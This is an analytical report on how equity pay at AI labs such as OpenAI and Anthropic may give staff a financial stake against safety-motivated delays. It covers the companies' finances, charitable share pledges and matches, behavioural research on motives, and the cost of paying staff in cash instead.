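OpenAI's accounts suggest that its computing costs grew much faster than its pay costs. Spending on pay and benefits roughly doubled from $7.06 million in 2016 to $15.4 million in 2018. Cloud computing cost $2.33 million in 2016. The 2018 filing shows about $30.8 million in spending beyond pay, rent, legal fees and other itemised costs, and most of it was presumably for cloud computing. If so, computing costs rose about thirteenfold in two years.

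The founders expected this to continue. In July 2017 Sutskever asked to increase the number of graphics processors from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that human-level AI might eventually take up to $10 billion in hardware. He also wanted to expand the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. OpenAI (2024) says in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. OpenAI published that account while Musk was suing it, so it had an interest in making the change look necessary, but the emails and tax filings support the account.

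Much of Musk's early testimony at the 2026 trial was also about the founders' search for enough money to compete with Google and other for-profit companies, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk had given about $38 million of the $1 billion he first pledged, and that $38 million would have covered only about 15 months of computing at the 2018 rate.

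The jury sided with OpenAI after less than two hours. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew of the for-profit plans, supported them and sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict is therefore little evidence of why OpenAI began giving its staff equity.

Recruiting was also part of the discussion. In August 2017, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the other founders, wrote in her notes that they were concerned the proposed pool of shares for employees was too small. Those talks collapsed the next month over Musk's demand for control. In January 2018, when Brockman complained of losing people over pay, he was hoping to have 900 staff by the end of 2020. When OpenAI announced the new company in March 2019, it said it needed to invest more in computing and talent and wanted to "attract employees with startup-like equity".

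The need for computers explains why OpenAI sold stakes to investors, but not why it gave them to staff. OpenAI could have used some of the investors' money to pay higher salaries. An extra $300,000 a year for each of 900 employees would have cost $270 million, which is affordable for a company that raises billions but more than five times what OpenAI took in during 2018. Equity let it compete for staff without spending that cash. OpenAI probably created the company to pay for computing, and gave employees a share of it to help with recruiting and save cash.

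OpenAI tried to limit the resulting conflict of interest. The company it formed in 2019 capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and capped employees' returns too. Staff had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its charter came before their financial stakes. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

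The cap did little to change the incentive to move fast. If an employee's units were worth $100,000 when OpenAI granted them and were capped at 100 times that amount, the employee could still gain almost $10 million. Until the units approached the cap, any delay that lowered the company's value would cost the employee money. The voting rule addressed the problem more directly, because it kept people with financial stakes out of the decisions where those stakes mattered most.

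### What the founders said about their own motives

The emails also contain a rare admission that the prospect of equity affected a decision about safety. During the 2017 talks, Musk wanted a majority stake and initial control of the planned company. On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him and Altman that this could let Musk become a dictator if the company built human-level AI. They said they hadn't pushed on this earlier because they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had thought their equity was good enough that they didn't need to worry.

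This case is closer to the real question than most experiments are, because the people involved were running an AI lab and the issue was who would control its technology. It is limited as evidence because they were apologising during a tense negotiation, and they also said they had kept quiet for fear of damaging the relationship. They did raise the problem before making a final commitment, and they lost the deal as a result. But they hadn't yet received any shares, which suggests that a lab can't remove the incentive just by delaying its grants.

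OpenAI was also competing hard before it had any equity to offer. Musk wrote in February 2016 that the lab would either get the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". The first item on Sutskever's list of requirements in July 2017 was to have the best AI results each year. Under the same pay system, OpenAI wrote its charter of April 2018, which promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first. A lab that pays its staff in cash and outside stock can evidently both race and promise to stop racing. OpenAI kept the charter after moving to equity, so the change in pay didn't immediately change its stated policy.

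### A chief executive without direct equity

Altman has held no direct equity in OpenAI, which makes him an unusual test of whether a leader without shares will be more cautious. Fortune (2024) reported that his 2023 salary was $76,001. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity and did the job because he loved it.

*Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024) reports that investors were pressing Sam Altman to accept a stake in OpenAI in September 2024. One proposal was for 7% of the company, worth about $10.5 billion at the valuation then under discussion. Had he held that stake, a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 20% would have cost him $2.1 billion.

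But his reported reason for resisting was speed, not caution. According to a source quoted by Goldman and colleagues, he said that people who didn't understand the motivation of "getting to helpful AGI faster" shouldn't be investing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most work at least as well as people.) The remark is second-hand, but it fits OpenAI's record under his leadership, which includes the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

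Altman's other investments complicate the case. He confirmed at the 2026 trial that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg. The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer challenged him for not disclosing an indirect interest to the Senate. Altman also held more than $2 billion in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

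Most of that was in Helion, a company trying to produce electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman owns about a third of it, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to GeekWire. Helion would gain from high electricity demand, including demand from data centres, whichever lab uses them. If a joint pause cut Helion's value by 30%, Altman would lose about $500 million. A delay by OpenAI alone would probably cost him much less, since other labs would still need power. His wealth is therefore more like a holding spread across the AI sector than like cash.

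Altman testified that he recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion by staying out of the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms. He also said that OpenAI has never bought power from Helion, although the two companies signed an agreement in 2024 that could let it do so. Such recusal addresses the risk that OpenAI might overpay a company he owns, but it doesn't cover decisions about how fast to develop AI, which could affect Helion's value even if the two companies never traded.

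Brockman, by contrast, earned $175,000 in salary in 2016 and now has a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*. Because he and Altman have led the same company, OpenAI's record can't show whether Altman, who has no direct equity, was the more careful of the two. Altman's case does show that a chief executive can lead a very fast-moving lab without owning its shares directly.

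### Evaluators and government institutes

Organizations that test AI models hire from the same pool of researchers as the labs but have no lab shares to offer. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit founded by Beth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, measures what AI models can do without human help. It has advertised salaries of several hundred thousand dollars for technical staff, which is comparable to cash pay at a lab but far below total pay there, including stock.

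The UK government's AI Security Institute pays less. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, using a special allowance to raise pay above ordinary civil-service salaries. The top figure is about $190,000, close to the basic salary OpenAI offered ten years earlier and roughly an eighth of OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025. The institute still hired Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist, and Jade Leung, also formerly of OpenAI, as chief technology officer.

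Senior recruits like these may already have earned enough at a lab to accept a pay cut, and METR and the institute offer work that a lab can't, such as testing models from several companies. Their hiring success is therefore weak evidence that a lab could pay its own engineers at the same level. It is better evidence that a few skilled people will take evaluation jobs without equity, and a lab would need only a few for a small group of risk evaluators. The number of people METR and the institute lose to labs matters just as much, but there is no good public count.

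People an evaluator hires from labs may still own lab shares. The evaluator therefore needs a rule like the US government's, requiring them to either sell the shares or stay out of tests of their former employer's models.

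## Shares pledged to charity at Anthropic and OpenAI

Lab staff can also reduce their holdings by giving shares away. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let employees donate equity, and Anthropic adds its own shares to their donations. A donation reduces the employee's own wealth, but the charity that receives the shares may lose more from a delay than the employee would have.

### Anthropic's match

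Anthropic gives three shares for each share that earlier hires pledge, on up to half of their equity. For people who joined from about 2025, it gives one share for each share pledged, on up to a quarter of their equity. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part, and cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that, at a share price of $95, they have pledged about $23 billion in stock and will draw roughly $53 billion in matches.

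These estimates imply an average match of 53 ÷ 23 ≈ 2.3 shares for each share pledged. If a fraction *x* of the pledged stock earns the 3-to-1 match and the rest earns 1-to-1, then

3*x* + (1 − *x*) = 2.3,

so *x* is about 0.65. Roughly two thirds of the pledged stock therefore comes from people on the older terms, who probably also have more say over releases.

At $95 a share, the staff's options and other awards would be worth about $270 billion, so the $23 billion pledged is less than a tenth of what they own. The true proportion is higher if some pledged shares had already gone to charity before the listing. A lone delay that cut the price by 20% would cost the staff about $49 billion, compared with $54 billion if they had pledged nothing, and would cost the charities another $15 billion.

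The company issues new shares to cover the match, which dilutes other shareholders. At $95 a share, the $53 billion match is about 560 million shares, or 3% of the company. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company has recorded a large non-cash expense for its giving. Paying the match in cash would have used about two thirds of the $81 billion that the listing raised.

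The matching shares are Class N stock, according to Pollard. They carry no votes, so the match gives charities no say in how fast the company moves. According to Anthropic's filing, Class N shares generally convert to ordinary Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so charities can sell them on the open market once any lockup ends.

An employee can make a legally binding pledge to give shares to charity years before transferring them. Once the shares are in a donor-advised fund, the employee can't take them back. But no rule sets a deadline for the fund to pay anything out, so a working charity may not receive any money until long after the employee has given up the shares.

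### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity, which comes to $112 billion at the listing price. They have promised more than five times as many shares as the rest of the staff have pledged. But Canelakes reports that the company's filing describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates, amounts or recipients. TechCrunch left them out of its estimate of Anthropic's charitable commitments.

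If a founder with $20 billion were certain to keep the promise, only $800 million of the $4 billion lost to a lone delay would be a personal loss. If they later changed their mind, the full $4 billion would be. Outsiders can't tell whether a founder will keep the promise, and the founder may not know either. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, who edits a publication on philanthropy, expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

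Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay about AI's risks, where he argued that people who grow rich from the technology have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. Reducing the conflict of interest therefore doesn't seem to have been the main purpose. A promise to give the money away at some point serves the purpose Amodei described, but it does much less to keep the share price from influencing decisions today.

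The founders could make the gift final without losing control of the company. Sataua reports that each founder keeps a say in the special 50.1% vote as long as they hold at least 2% of the Class A shares they had at the listing. A founder who gave away the other 98% would have about $400 million left, and a unilateral delay would cost them $80 million instead of $4 billion. Their longer lockup delays most of the giving until 2027, but they could sign binding pledges now.

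Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early Anthropic investors who fund the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, moved their stake in the company into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it, according to Pollard.

### OpenAI's donation rounds

OpenAI staff have had to wait for the company to open a donation round to donate equity, as it did in 2021 and 2022. In early 2024, when employees could sell some of their equity in a tender offer, OpenAI told them to expect a chance to donate soon afterwards, then put the plan on hold indefinitely. The next round opened in November 2025, about 18 months late by one source's estimate (Field, 2025, *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*).

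According to the news-summary site AllMind, OpenAI said it needed the restriction to keep tight control over who owned the company, given its unusual structure. The round opened soon after OpenAI finished restructuring, which fits that explanation. But OpenAI had used the chance to donate equity as a selling point in recruiting, so the delay annoyed people who had counted on donating.

Participants also had little time. OpenAI strongly recommended taking tax or financial advice before donating, but the deadline was much shorter than the 20-business-day minimum for a tender offer. Field's source said the long hold and short notice left some people with fewer units to donate. Those people may have sold units in October 2025, when more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of equity. About 75 of the sellers reached the limit of $30 million each, and some then put their remaining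 shares into donor-advised funds, according to The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*.

A charity can receive more if a donor gives shares than if the donor sells them and gives the cash. A unit sold at the October price brought about $430, and by the November round it was worth about $483. The donor also owes tax on a sale, so selling $1 million of units that cost almost nothing leaves $762,000 after federal tax at 23.8%. Giving the units directly passes on the full $1 million, or 31% more. AllMind puts the advantage at up to 40%, which is plausible for someone who also pays state tax.

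Because of the delay, people who wanted to give equity away in 2024 still owned it throughout 2025, so they kept the conflict of interest. A lab that relies on donations to reduce its staff's financial incentive to race needs to let them donate whenever they like, or at least on dates it can't postpone.

### The standard example with a pledge

Suppose the researcher with $10 million in Anthropic shares joined early and pledges half. The researcher keeps $5 million, and the charities get the other $5 million plus a $15 million match, for a total of $20 million. A lone delay then costs the researcher $1 million instead of $2 million, but it costs the charities $4 million. In a joint pause, the researcher loses $1.5 million instead of $3 million, and the charities lose $6 million.

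Whether the pledge makes the researcher more willing to delay depends on how much they care about the charities' money. Let *v* be the value to them of a dollar for charity, measured in dollars for themselves. If *v* is 0.1, they would give up 10 cents of their own for the charity to have another dollar. Let *E* be the value of their shares, *p* the fraction they pledge, *m* the number of matching shares for each pledged share and *d* the fall in the share price. Without a pledge, the delay costs them *dE*. With one, it costs them

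*d*[(1 − *p*)*E* + *v*(1 + *m*)*pE*].

This is smaller than *dE* only if *v*(1 + *m*) is less than 1, which means

*v* < 1/(1 + *m*).

With a 3-to-1 match, pledging lowers the researcher's stake only if they value a dollar to charity at less than 25 cents. The threshold is 50 cents with a 1-to-1 match and a dollar with no match. The table shows the cost of a lone delay to the researcher, valuing each dollar the charities lose at *v*. Without a pledge, the cost is always $2 million.

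| Value of a charity dollar to the researcher | Half pledged, 3-to-1 match | A quarter pledged, 1-to-1 match | Half pledged, no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| 10 cents | $1.4 million | $1.6 million | $1.1 million |
| 25 cents | $2 million | $1.75 million | $1.25 million |
| 50 cents | $3 million | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| $1 | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2 million |

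A generous match does the most to persuade staff to give, but it is also the most likely to make them less financially neutral. An unmatched gift does more for neutrality per share donated, though fewer people will make one. The reports on OpenAI's rounds describe only unmatched gifts.

The rule assumes that the researcher would otherwise have kept the money. Many Anthropic employees planned to give a lot away in any case. If the researcher would have donated a fraction *q* of the pledged shares without the scheme, the limit falls to

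*v* < (1 − *q*)/(1 + *m* − *q*).

With a 3-to-1 match and *q* at one half, the limit is about 14 cents. If they would have given all of the pledged shares anyway, the limit is zero, so the match raises their stake if they care about the charities at all.

Under a voluntary scheme, someone who would otherwise have kept the money, and who compares only what each dollar is worth to them, will pledge when (1 + *m*) dollars for charity are worth more to them than one dollar of their own. Pledging raises their stake under exactly the same condition. The people whose stake a pledge would lower care least about charity, so they have the least reason to sign up. The scheme can still reduce the conflict for people who pledge for other reasons, such as habit, the example of colleagues or a wish to depend less on the share price.

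### Private loss and moral reasons

According to the argument for pledged shares, losing your own money is frightening in a way that having a smaller donor-advised fund isn't, because only your own money can pay for your house or let you resign. On this view, the researcher's own $1 million loss could bias their judgment, but they can consider the charities' $4 million loss calmly. The warning with a 2% chance of causing a delay would then have an expected private cost of $20,000 instead of $40,000.

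The scheme may not calm that fear much. If every doubling of the researcher's wealth matters equally to them and they have no other savings, a 20% fall in the shares hurts as much from $5 million as from $10 million. If they also have $2 million in the bank, the same fall takes their total wealth from $12 million to $10 million without the pledge, or from $7 million to $6 million with it, which is only about 15% less painful. Selling shares and keeping the cash would help more, because it adds to their savings as well as reducing their stake.

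The opposing view is that charity gives people a respectable reason to want a higher share price. A researcher who thinks about buying a new house may realize that they are biased, while one who thinks about donating malaria nets may not. OpenAI's chair openly gives a version of this reason in Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, which says that the nonprofit's stake, and so its money for philanthropy, grows as the company succeeds. That is true, and it would be a reason against almost any costly delay.

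The moral reason to want a high share price can be large. If the best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000, the $4 million that charities lose in the standard example could have saved 800 lives. A donor who cares about charity in general also has to consider everyone else's gifts. At the listing price, Anthropic's own charitable fund, the staff's pledges and the matches came to about $136 billion, and the founders' pledges would add $112 billion. A 20% fall would reduce the total by about $50 billion, enough to save ten million lives at the same rate. One researcher's $20 million is less than a hundredth of 1% of the total, so pledging it barely changes this donor's moral reason to want a high share price but halves the private one, which is a decent argument for making the pledge.

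The same arithmetic limits how much the moral reason should count. The ten million lives that $50 billion would save at $5,000 each are about 0.12% of the world's population. Someone who wanted only to save lives would accept the delay if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points, even before counting future generations. The real threshold is lower still, because no charity could spend $50 billion and keep saving lives at $5,000 each. An honest altruist should therefore be far more willing to delay over a catastrophic danger than someone thinking only about the value of their shares, whose threshold was 20 points. The risk is that the money leads the altruist to underestimate the danger, for example by putting it at 0.05 points when it is really 0.5.

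### What experiments show about charity as an incentive

People will work to earn money for a charity, although less hard than for themselves. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and varied who earned money from it.

| Payment for each 100 points | Average points when the worker received it | Average points when the Red Cross received it |
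|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 2,029 | 1,907 |
| 10 cents | 2,175 | 1,918 |

Workers whose score earned nothing for anybody averaged 1,521. A cent for charity therefore produced about three quarters of the extra effort that a cent of personal pay did, but paying the charity ten times as much had almost no further effect. If lab staff respond in the same way, they care only whether a charity gains, and a 3-to-1 match wouldn't make the moral reason four times as strong. The formula above would then exaggerate the match's harm. The comparison is weak, since the most the Red Cross typically earned from one person was about $2.

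Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2013), in *Self-Serving Altruism?*, found in three experiments that people cheated more, and felt less guilty about it, when someone else also benefited. An employee who keeps half of their shares and pledges the other half is in a similar position, because a high share price benefits both them and a good cause. Someone who had given everything away would have no personal gain to justify by pointing to the charity.

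A pledge might also affect conduct through moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after a good deed because the deed seems to excuse it. A researcher who has promised $5 million to charity may feel that nobody could accuse them of greed, and so check their own judgment less carefully. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had just done or recalled a good deed would behave worse than a random person who hadn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

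The true effect is probably smaller. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* One method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to about zero. Most of the original studies also tested small good deeds followed minutes later by small temptations, which isn't much like a pledge that someone signs when joining a company and lives with for years.

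The best workplace evidence comes from List and Momeni's *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017). They hired more than 3,000 people for a short online job and told some of them that the employer was giving to charity. About 20% more workers shirked when the employer gave. The experiment is closer to Anthropic's match than most laboratory studies because the employer's giving was part of the job. But shirking hurt only the employer, and people may be slower to excuse themselves for ignoring a danger to the public.

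Costly giving may even make people behave better afterwards. Gneezy, Imas and colleagues found in *Paying to Be Nice* (2012) that people who had made a costly contribution tended to go on behaving well, apparently because they saw it as a sign of what kind of person they were. A good deed that cost them nothing didn't have this effect and could lead to licensing, where people feel free to behave worse after doing good. Giving up shares is certainly costly once they are worth $5 million. But many employees pledged when they joined, when the shares were worth far less and they couldn't have sold them, so it may have felt nearly free. I would not put much weight on licensing in either direction; the worry about mixed motives has better support.

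### Charities that depend on the share price

A donor-advised fund that keeps its Anthropic shares exposes the charities it supports to changes in the company's value. Suppose an AI safety group spends $10 million a year and gets half of it from such funds. If the share price falls 20% and the donors cut their grants in proportion, the group loses $1 million a year and may have to lay people off. If the price halves, it loses $2.5 million. Its employees' jobs depend partly on the share price, even though they own no lab shares.

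This matters most for groups that check the labs' work. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends outside reviews of companies' safety claims and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviews. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic stock could then still lose much of its budget if its findings lowered the share price.

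Nonprofits deal with this in different ways. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has usually been stricter. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, three research groups, had no published policy on gifts from lab staff. (Transformer has a stake in this subject too, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which advises donors of this kind.)

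Two much larger pools of charitable money are exposed in the same way. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline, which is reportedly the $83 listing price. The first addition could come at $124.50 a share, according to Canelakes, when 2% of the company would be worth about $45 billion. The shares closed at $106.45 on November 30, about 15% below that price. A delay that held the price just below $124.50 could cost the fund far more than the fall in the value of its existing shares, because the board could not yet add the new ones.

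The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 20% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $33 billion, about 800 times what it gave in 2025. Because the foundation spends so little of what it owns, this needn't affect any charity for years. But its directors are supposed to put the mission before the company's profits, and nearly all of the foundation's wealth depends on the company's value.

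Selling the shares promptly would remove most of this exposure. If the donor-advised fund in the standard example sells its $20 million of shares as soon as it can and holds cash or bonds, a lone delay costs the charities nothing and the researcher $1 million. The researcher's total stake is then half what it was without the pledge, however much they care about charity, so the 1/(1 + *m*) rule no longer applies. If the fund buys a broad index instead, a joint pause costs the charities about $2.9 million, compared with $6 million if it keeps the Anthropic shares.

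Many sponsors of donor-advised funds sell donated stock quickly, but some let large donors keep it. Anthropic could prevent this by matching only gifts to funds that agree to sell on a fixed schedule. The sales would have to be gradual. At $95 a share, the pledges and matches come to about 800 million shares, close to the 980 million that the company offered at its listing, and the lockup prevents most of them from being sold until spring.

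Donors may resist selling because they expect the share price to rise. A fund that sold in early 2026, when Anthropic was worth $350 billion, would have missed most of the rise to $1.5 trillion, leaving charities with much less to spend. But the shares could just as easily have fallen. Charities that had relied on grants from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX suddenly lost promised money in 2022, and some had to return what they had already received. Donations of lawfully earned shares don't carry the risk of repayment, as the charity blogger Jeff Kaufman told Transformer, but the shares can still lose half their value.

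Recipients still depend on the donors after the shares are sold. A group campaigning to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, is unlikely to get much money from people who work at an AI lab, whether the donors' funds hold Anthropic stock or government bonds. The donors also still own the shares they didn't pledge, and later gifts will be smaller if the price falls. A reviewer that wants to be able to report bad news about Anthropic would need either several years' funding in hand that donors can't withdraw, or a policy like METR's of refusing gifts that create this dependence.

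## What it costs to recruit and keep staff without equity

If a lab switches to salary-heavy or index-linked pay, rather than granting shares that staff later sell or donate, it has to find other ways to get the benefits of paying in equity. Equity saves the lab cash, attracts people who expect the company to grow, and makes leaving expensive for staff whose grants haven't fully vested. A rich lab could do without the cash saving fairly easily, but the other two benefits are harder to replace.

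### Why companies pay ordinary staff in shares

Equity can be worth less to employees than it costs the company, because an employee may have most of their wealth in that one company, while a pension fund can spread its money over hundreds. *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives* (Hall and Murphy, 2002) calculates how much guaranteed cash would be worth as much to such an employee as their options. For someone who dislikes risk, the amount is well below what the options cost the company. *The Efficiency of Equity-Linked Compensation* (Meulbroek, 2001) uses another method and estimates that managers with all their wealth in their employer would value their equity at about 70% of its cost at an average New York Stock Exchange company, and about 53% at internet companies, whose share prices were more volatile.

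If an employee values equity at 53% of its market value, a $1.5 million grant is worth about $800,000 to them. The lab could instead sell the same shares to investors for $1.5 million, pay the employee $1 million in cash and keep $500,000, which would leave both better off. Companies that grant equity to all employees presumably gain something that makes up for this loss.

A young company may benefit from paying staff in equity simply because it can't raise the money to pay them in cash. Core and Guay (2001) found in *Stock Option Plans for Non-Executive Employees* that companies grant more options to ordinary staff when they need capital and have trouble getting it.

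In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2005) used data on grants to middle managers to test explanations for why companies grant options. They rejected the idea that options are meant to make these managers work harder, since one manager has too little effect on the share price to justify the risk. The data better fitted the explanations that options attract people who are optimistic about the company and that they help to keep staff.

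Bergman and Jenter (2007) examined the first of these in *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*. An optimistic employee may accept a dollar of equity in place of more than a dollar of salary, which makes equity cheap for the company. But if the company is listed, an optimist can also buy its shares directly, so the company saves money only if the shares are overpriced or staff prefer its options to anything they can buy themselves. Bergman and Jenter found that companies granted options widely when employees were likely to be too optimistic. On this reasoning, Anthropic's shares became a weaker recruiting tool when it listed, because people who were optimistic about the company no longer had to work there to own them.

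*The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) found that fewer employees left after a company made a large grant of options to ordinary staff. But in the third year after the grant, departures rose by as much as they had fallen in total before, so the options mostly delayed departures. That delay may still be valuable to a lab that expects the next two years to decide the AI race.

Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) studied what happened when chief executives' options vested early in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*. Before a 2005 accounting rule took effect, many companies let existing options vest at once to avoid recording them as an expense. Afterwards, the share of chief executives who left voluntarily rose from about 6% to 19%. The rule was the main reason for the early vesting, so the increase didn't come from executives arranging to vest early because they already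 planned to leave. The effect may be smaller for most staff, who receive fewer outside offers than chief executives, but well-known AI researchers also receive many offers.

The value of equity also tends to rise with rivals' offers. Oyer (2004), in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*, points out that rivals tend to bid more for a company's staff when the whole industry is doing well, which is also when the company's own shares are up. An employee's unvested grant then rises along with outside offers, without renegotiation. A fixed cash bonus can't do this, but an account that tracks an AI-sector basket can, perhaps better than the employer's shares, because it also rises when only the rivals are doing well. A broad index would do it less reliably. The basket is therefore the easiest substitute for equity in recruiting and retaining staff, though a joint pause would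 cost them as much as before.

### Pay competition in 2025 and 2026

The Information reported that OpenAI told investors its stock pay rose more than fivefold in 2024 to $4.4 billion, or 119% of revenue. OpenAI expected the proportion to fall to 45% in 2025 and below 10% by the end of the decade. The 2025 forecast was about right, since stock pay that year was about $6 billion, or 46% of the $13.07 billion in revenue given in Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. (CTech's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity* describes the 46% as salaries and benefits, but Fore describes it as stock pay, which fits the arithmetic.) If revenue grows as OpenAI expects, replacing the stock with cash will become more affordable each year.

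OpenAI's British subsidiary employed 110 people on average in 2025, at a cost of about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Eastmoney's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026) splits the total into £87.3 million of wages and £168 million of share awards, or about £790,000 and £1.53 million per person. To replace the awards with cash at full value, the subsidiary would have to nearly triple its wages.

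Meta pushed up researchers' pay in the summer of 2025, when it reportedly offered some of them packages of salary and stock worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in a few cases as much as $1 billion. That August, OpenAI gave its research and engineering teams one-time bonuses, worth several million dollars for some people, according to CTech. Around the end of the year, it also dropped a rule that staff had to stay six months before they could benefit from their stock options. This made the company easier to leave, but recruits no longer risked leaving without any equity if the job went badly. OpenAI evidently cared more about recruiting people than about keeping those who wanted to leave within months.

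Even a very large pay package may not keep a researcher. One whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September 2026 after a year there, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026).

The best comparison of retention comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which published it in 2025, before Meta made most of its offers. About 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction, and almost 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. All four companies paid heavily in equity, so we can't tell from these figures how retention would change without it. They do suggest that retention doesn't depend only on the size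 of the package, since Meta was known for paying well and had the lowest rate.

Anthropic's staff now have much more to lose by leaving. When the company listed, they held 1.03 billion unvested restricted stock units, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At $83 each, these were worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee on average. A rival would have to offer the average employee at least $16 million to compensate them for leaving.

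Fixed cash would have given Anthropic's staff much less reason to stay. At the end of September, the company still had $32.3 billion of expense to record for its restricted stock units, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). Companies generally record these units at their value on the day they are granted, so the figure is a rough guide to what the unvested units were worth then. If Anthropic had promised that amount in dollars, the average employee would give up about $6 million by leaving, instead of $16 million. The company would also owe much less, and its staff would have missed most of the rise in the units' value.

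### The cost of replacing one year's grants

Anthropic recorded $1.07 billion of stock pay in the third quarter of 2026, or $4.3 billion annualized. This probably understates a year of new grants, because part of it comes from older grants made at much lower prices. Spreading the $32.3 billion over four years gives $8.1 billion a year. Paying 5,300 people the $1.5 million that OpenAI's staff averaged in 2025 gives almost the same figure, so $8 billion is a reasonable estimate. It would be too low if Anthropic's recent hires receive much larger grants than OpenAI's did.

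A lab could replace equity for all staff or only for those who judge risk, such as people who test models for danger, lead the safety teams or sit on a release committee. The table assumes 100 such people, each receiving $3 million of stock a year. That is the middle of the $2 million to $4 million range that an investor at Menlo Ventures gave Fore for research scientists at a well-funded start-up.

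| Who receives cash in place of new stock | Cost per year | Share of the lab's cash |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,300 staff at Anthropic | $8 billion | 6% of $131 billion, before the listing |
| 100 people who judge risk at Anthropic | $300 million | 0.2% |
| All 4,000 staff at OpenAI | $6 billion | 24% of about $25 billion, at the end of 2025 |
| 100 people who judge risk at OpenAI | $300 million | 1.2% |

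The $131 billion figure for Anthropic comes from Mowshowitz. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. The listing then raised close to $93.5 billion, according to *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (EconoTimes, 2026), though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders.

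Even so, $8 billion a year would be a burden. Anthropic's cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and paying everyone in cash would use up roughly all of it. The company has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But it spent $5 billion in a single quarter on computing rented at short notice and at high prices, so it could afford $2 billion a quarter for its staff if it considered the purpose important enough.

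OpenAI would find it harder. Its 2025 loss was about $8 billion, excluding stock pay and other non-cash items, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Another $6 billion in wages would have raised it to $14 billion. At that rate, the $25 billion OpenAI held at the end of the year would last less than two years instead of about three.

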